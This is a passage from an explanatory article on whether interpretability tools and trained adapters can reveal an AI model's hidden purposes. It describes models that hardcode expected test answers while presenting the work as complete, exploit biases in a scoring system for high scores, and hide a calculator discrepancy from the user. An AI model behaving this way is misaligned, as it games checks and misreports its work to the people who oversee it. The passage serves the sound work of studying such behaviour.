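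Anthropic similarly used tools for reading networks in its safety reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, to look for things the models hadn't written down, such as a suspicion that they were being tested. Karvonen and colleagues note that nobody knows the right answers in these cases, and that Anthropic mostly hedges in the reports about how far to trust the tools.

In one published case, a calculator returned a wrong result, and the model gave the user the right answer without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the problem and had relied on that answer rather than the calculator's. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four such cases and found that Claude Opus could have guessed each explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. The autoencoder therefore wasn't needed to come up with the explanations,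 though it may still have provided evidence for them.

This method would probably not have exposed the purpose behind the edited tests. The ideas of failing tests, expected results and passing would be active in any agent doing this task, whatever its purpose. A developer would need to know which of these ideas led to the edit, but Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools almost never described that connection in the behaviour they studied.

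### From planted purposes to unplanned ones

Training a model to report its real reasons requires examples where researchers already know those reasons. They get these examples by planting a reason or by finding one through experiments. But explanations are most valuable when the real reasons are unknown, and a model that learns to explain itself accurately in the known cases may not do so in the others.

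Some results suggest that gains from training often don't carry over to other kinds of questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hase and Potts in which a training method improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

Shenoy and colleagues tested the problem more directly. They normally trained the adapter on a base model and then used it to find habits that later training had added. A company's agent, however, would already have its unwanted purpose before anyone built an adapter for it, so they repeated the process with a base model that already had a hidden habit, which the adapter never learned to report. They did this for two habits. One, very close to the running example, was writing expected test answers into a program when the problem was impossible and presenting the result as a complete solution.

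Neither model had ever admitted its habit when asked directly. With the adapter, the models described it in 22% and 26% of responses when the habit was added later, and in 8% and 10% when it was there from the start. This is a large improvement, but in the second case a developer would still have to pick out about 8 to 10 correct descriptions from every 100 responses.

A model can also describe its habits without revealing the purpose they share. Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 biases in a system for scoring answers. The model described 16 of them, compared with 2 without the adapter, but it never said that its purpose in exploiting the biases was to get a high score. Similarly, a coding agent might admit to editing tests, hiding error messages and skipping slow checks without saying that it wanted only to look successful.

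Planted habits may also be easier to detect, because training a model on one narrow habit can leave traces that don't fit the prompt. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to keep a word secret, and others found the word by looking for concepts that were active in the network but absent from the conversation. This method would not isolate the cause when a coding agent edits a test because the test is failing, since the failure is in the prompt along with many things that had no effect.

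Testing whether a method carries over has the same difficulty, because scoring it also requires cases with known reasons. Developers can make the test harder by leaving whole categories of behaviour out of training, as Shenoy and colleagues did, or by using behaviour that nobody planted, as Karvonen and colleagues did. Success on these cases would justify more confidence in the method, but it wouldn't show how the method handles a purpose nobody has thought to look for, especially one the agent has learned to hide.

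For now, a model's account of its purpose is most useful as a hypothesis to test. If an agent says it was only trying to make the tests pass, its developers can give it a broken program whose tests already pass and see whether it stops without fixing the program. They should run the same experiment if it says it was trying to produce a working program.
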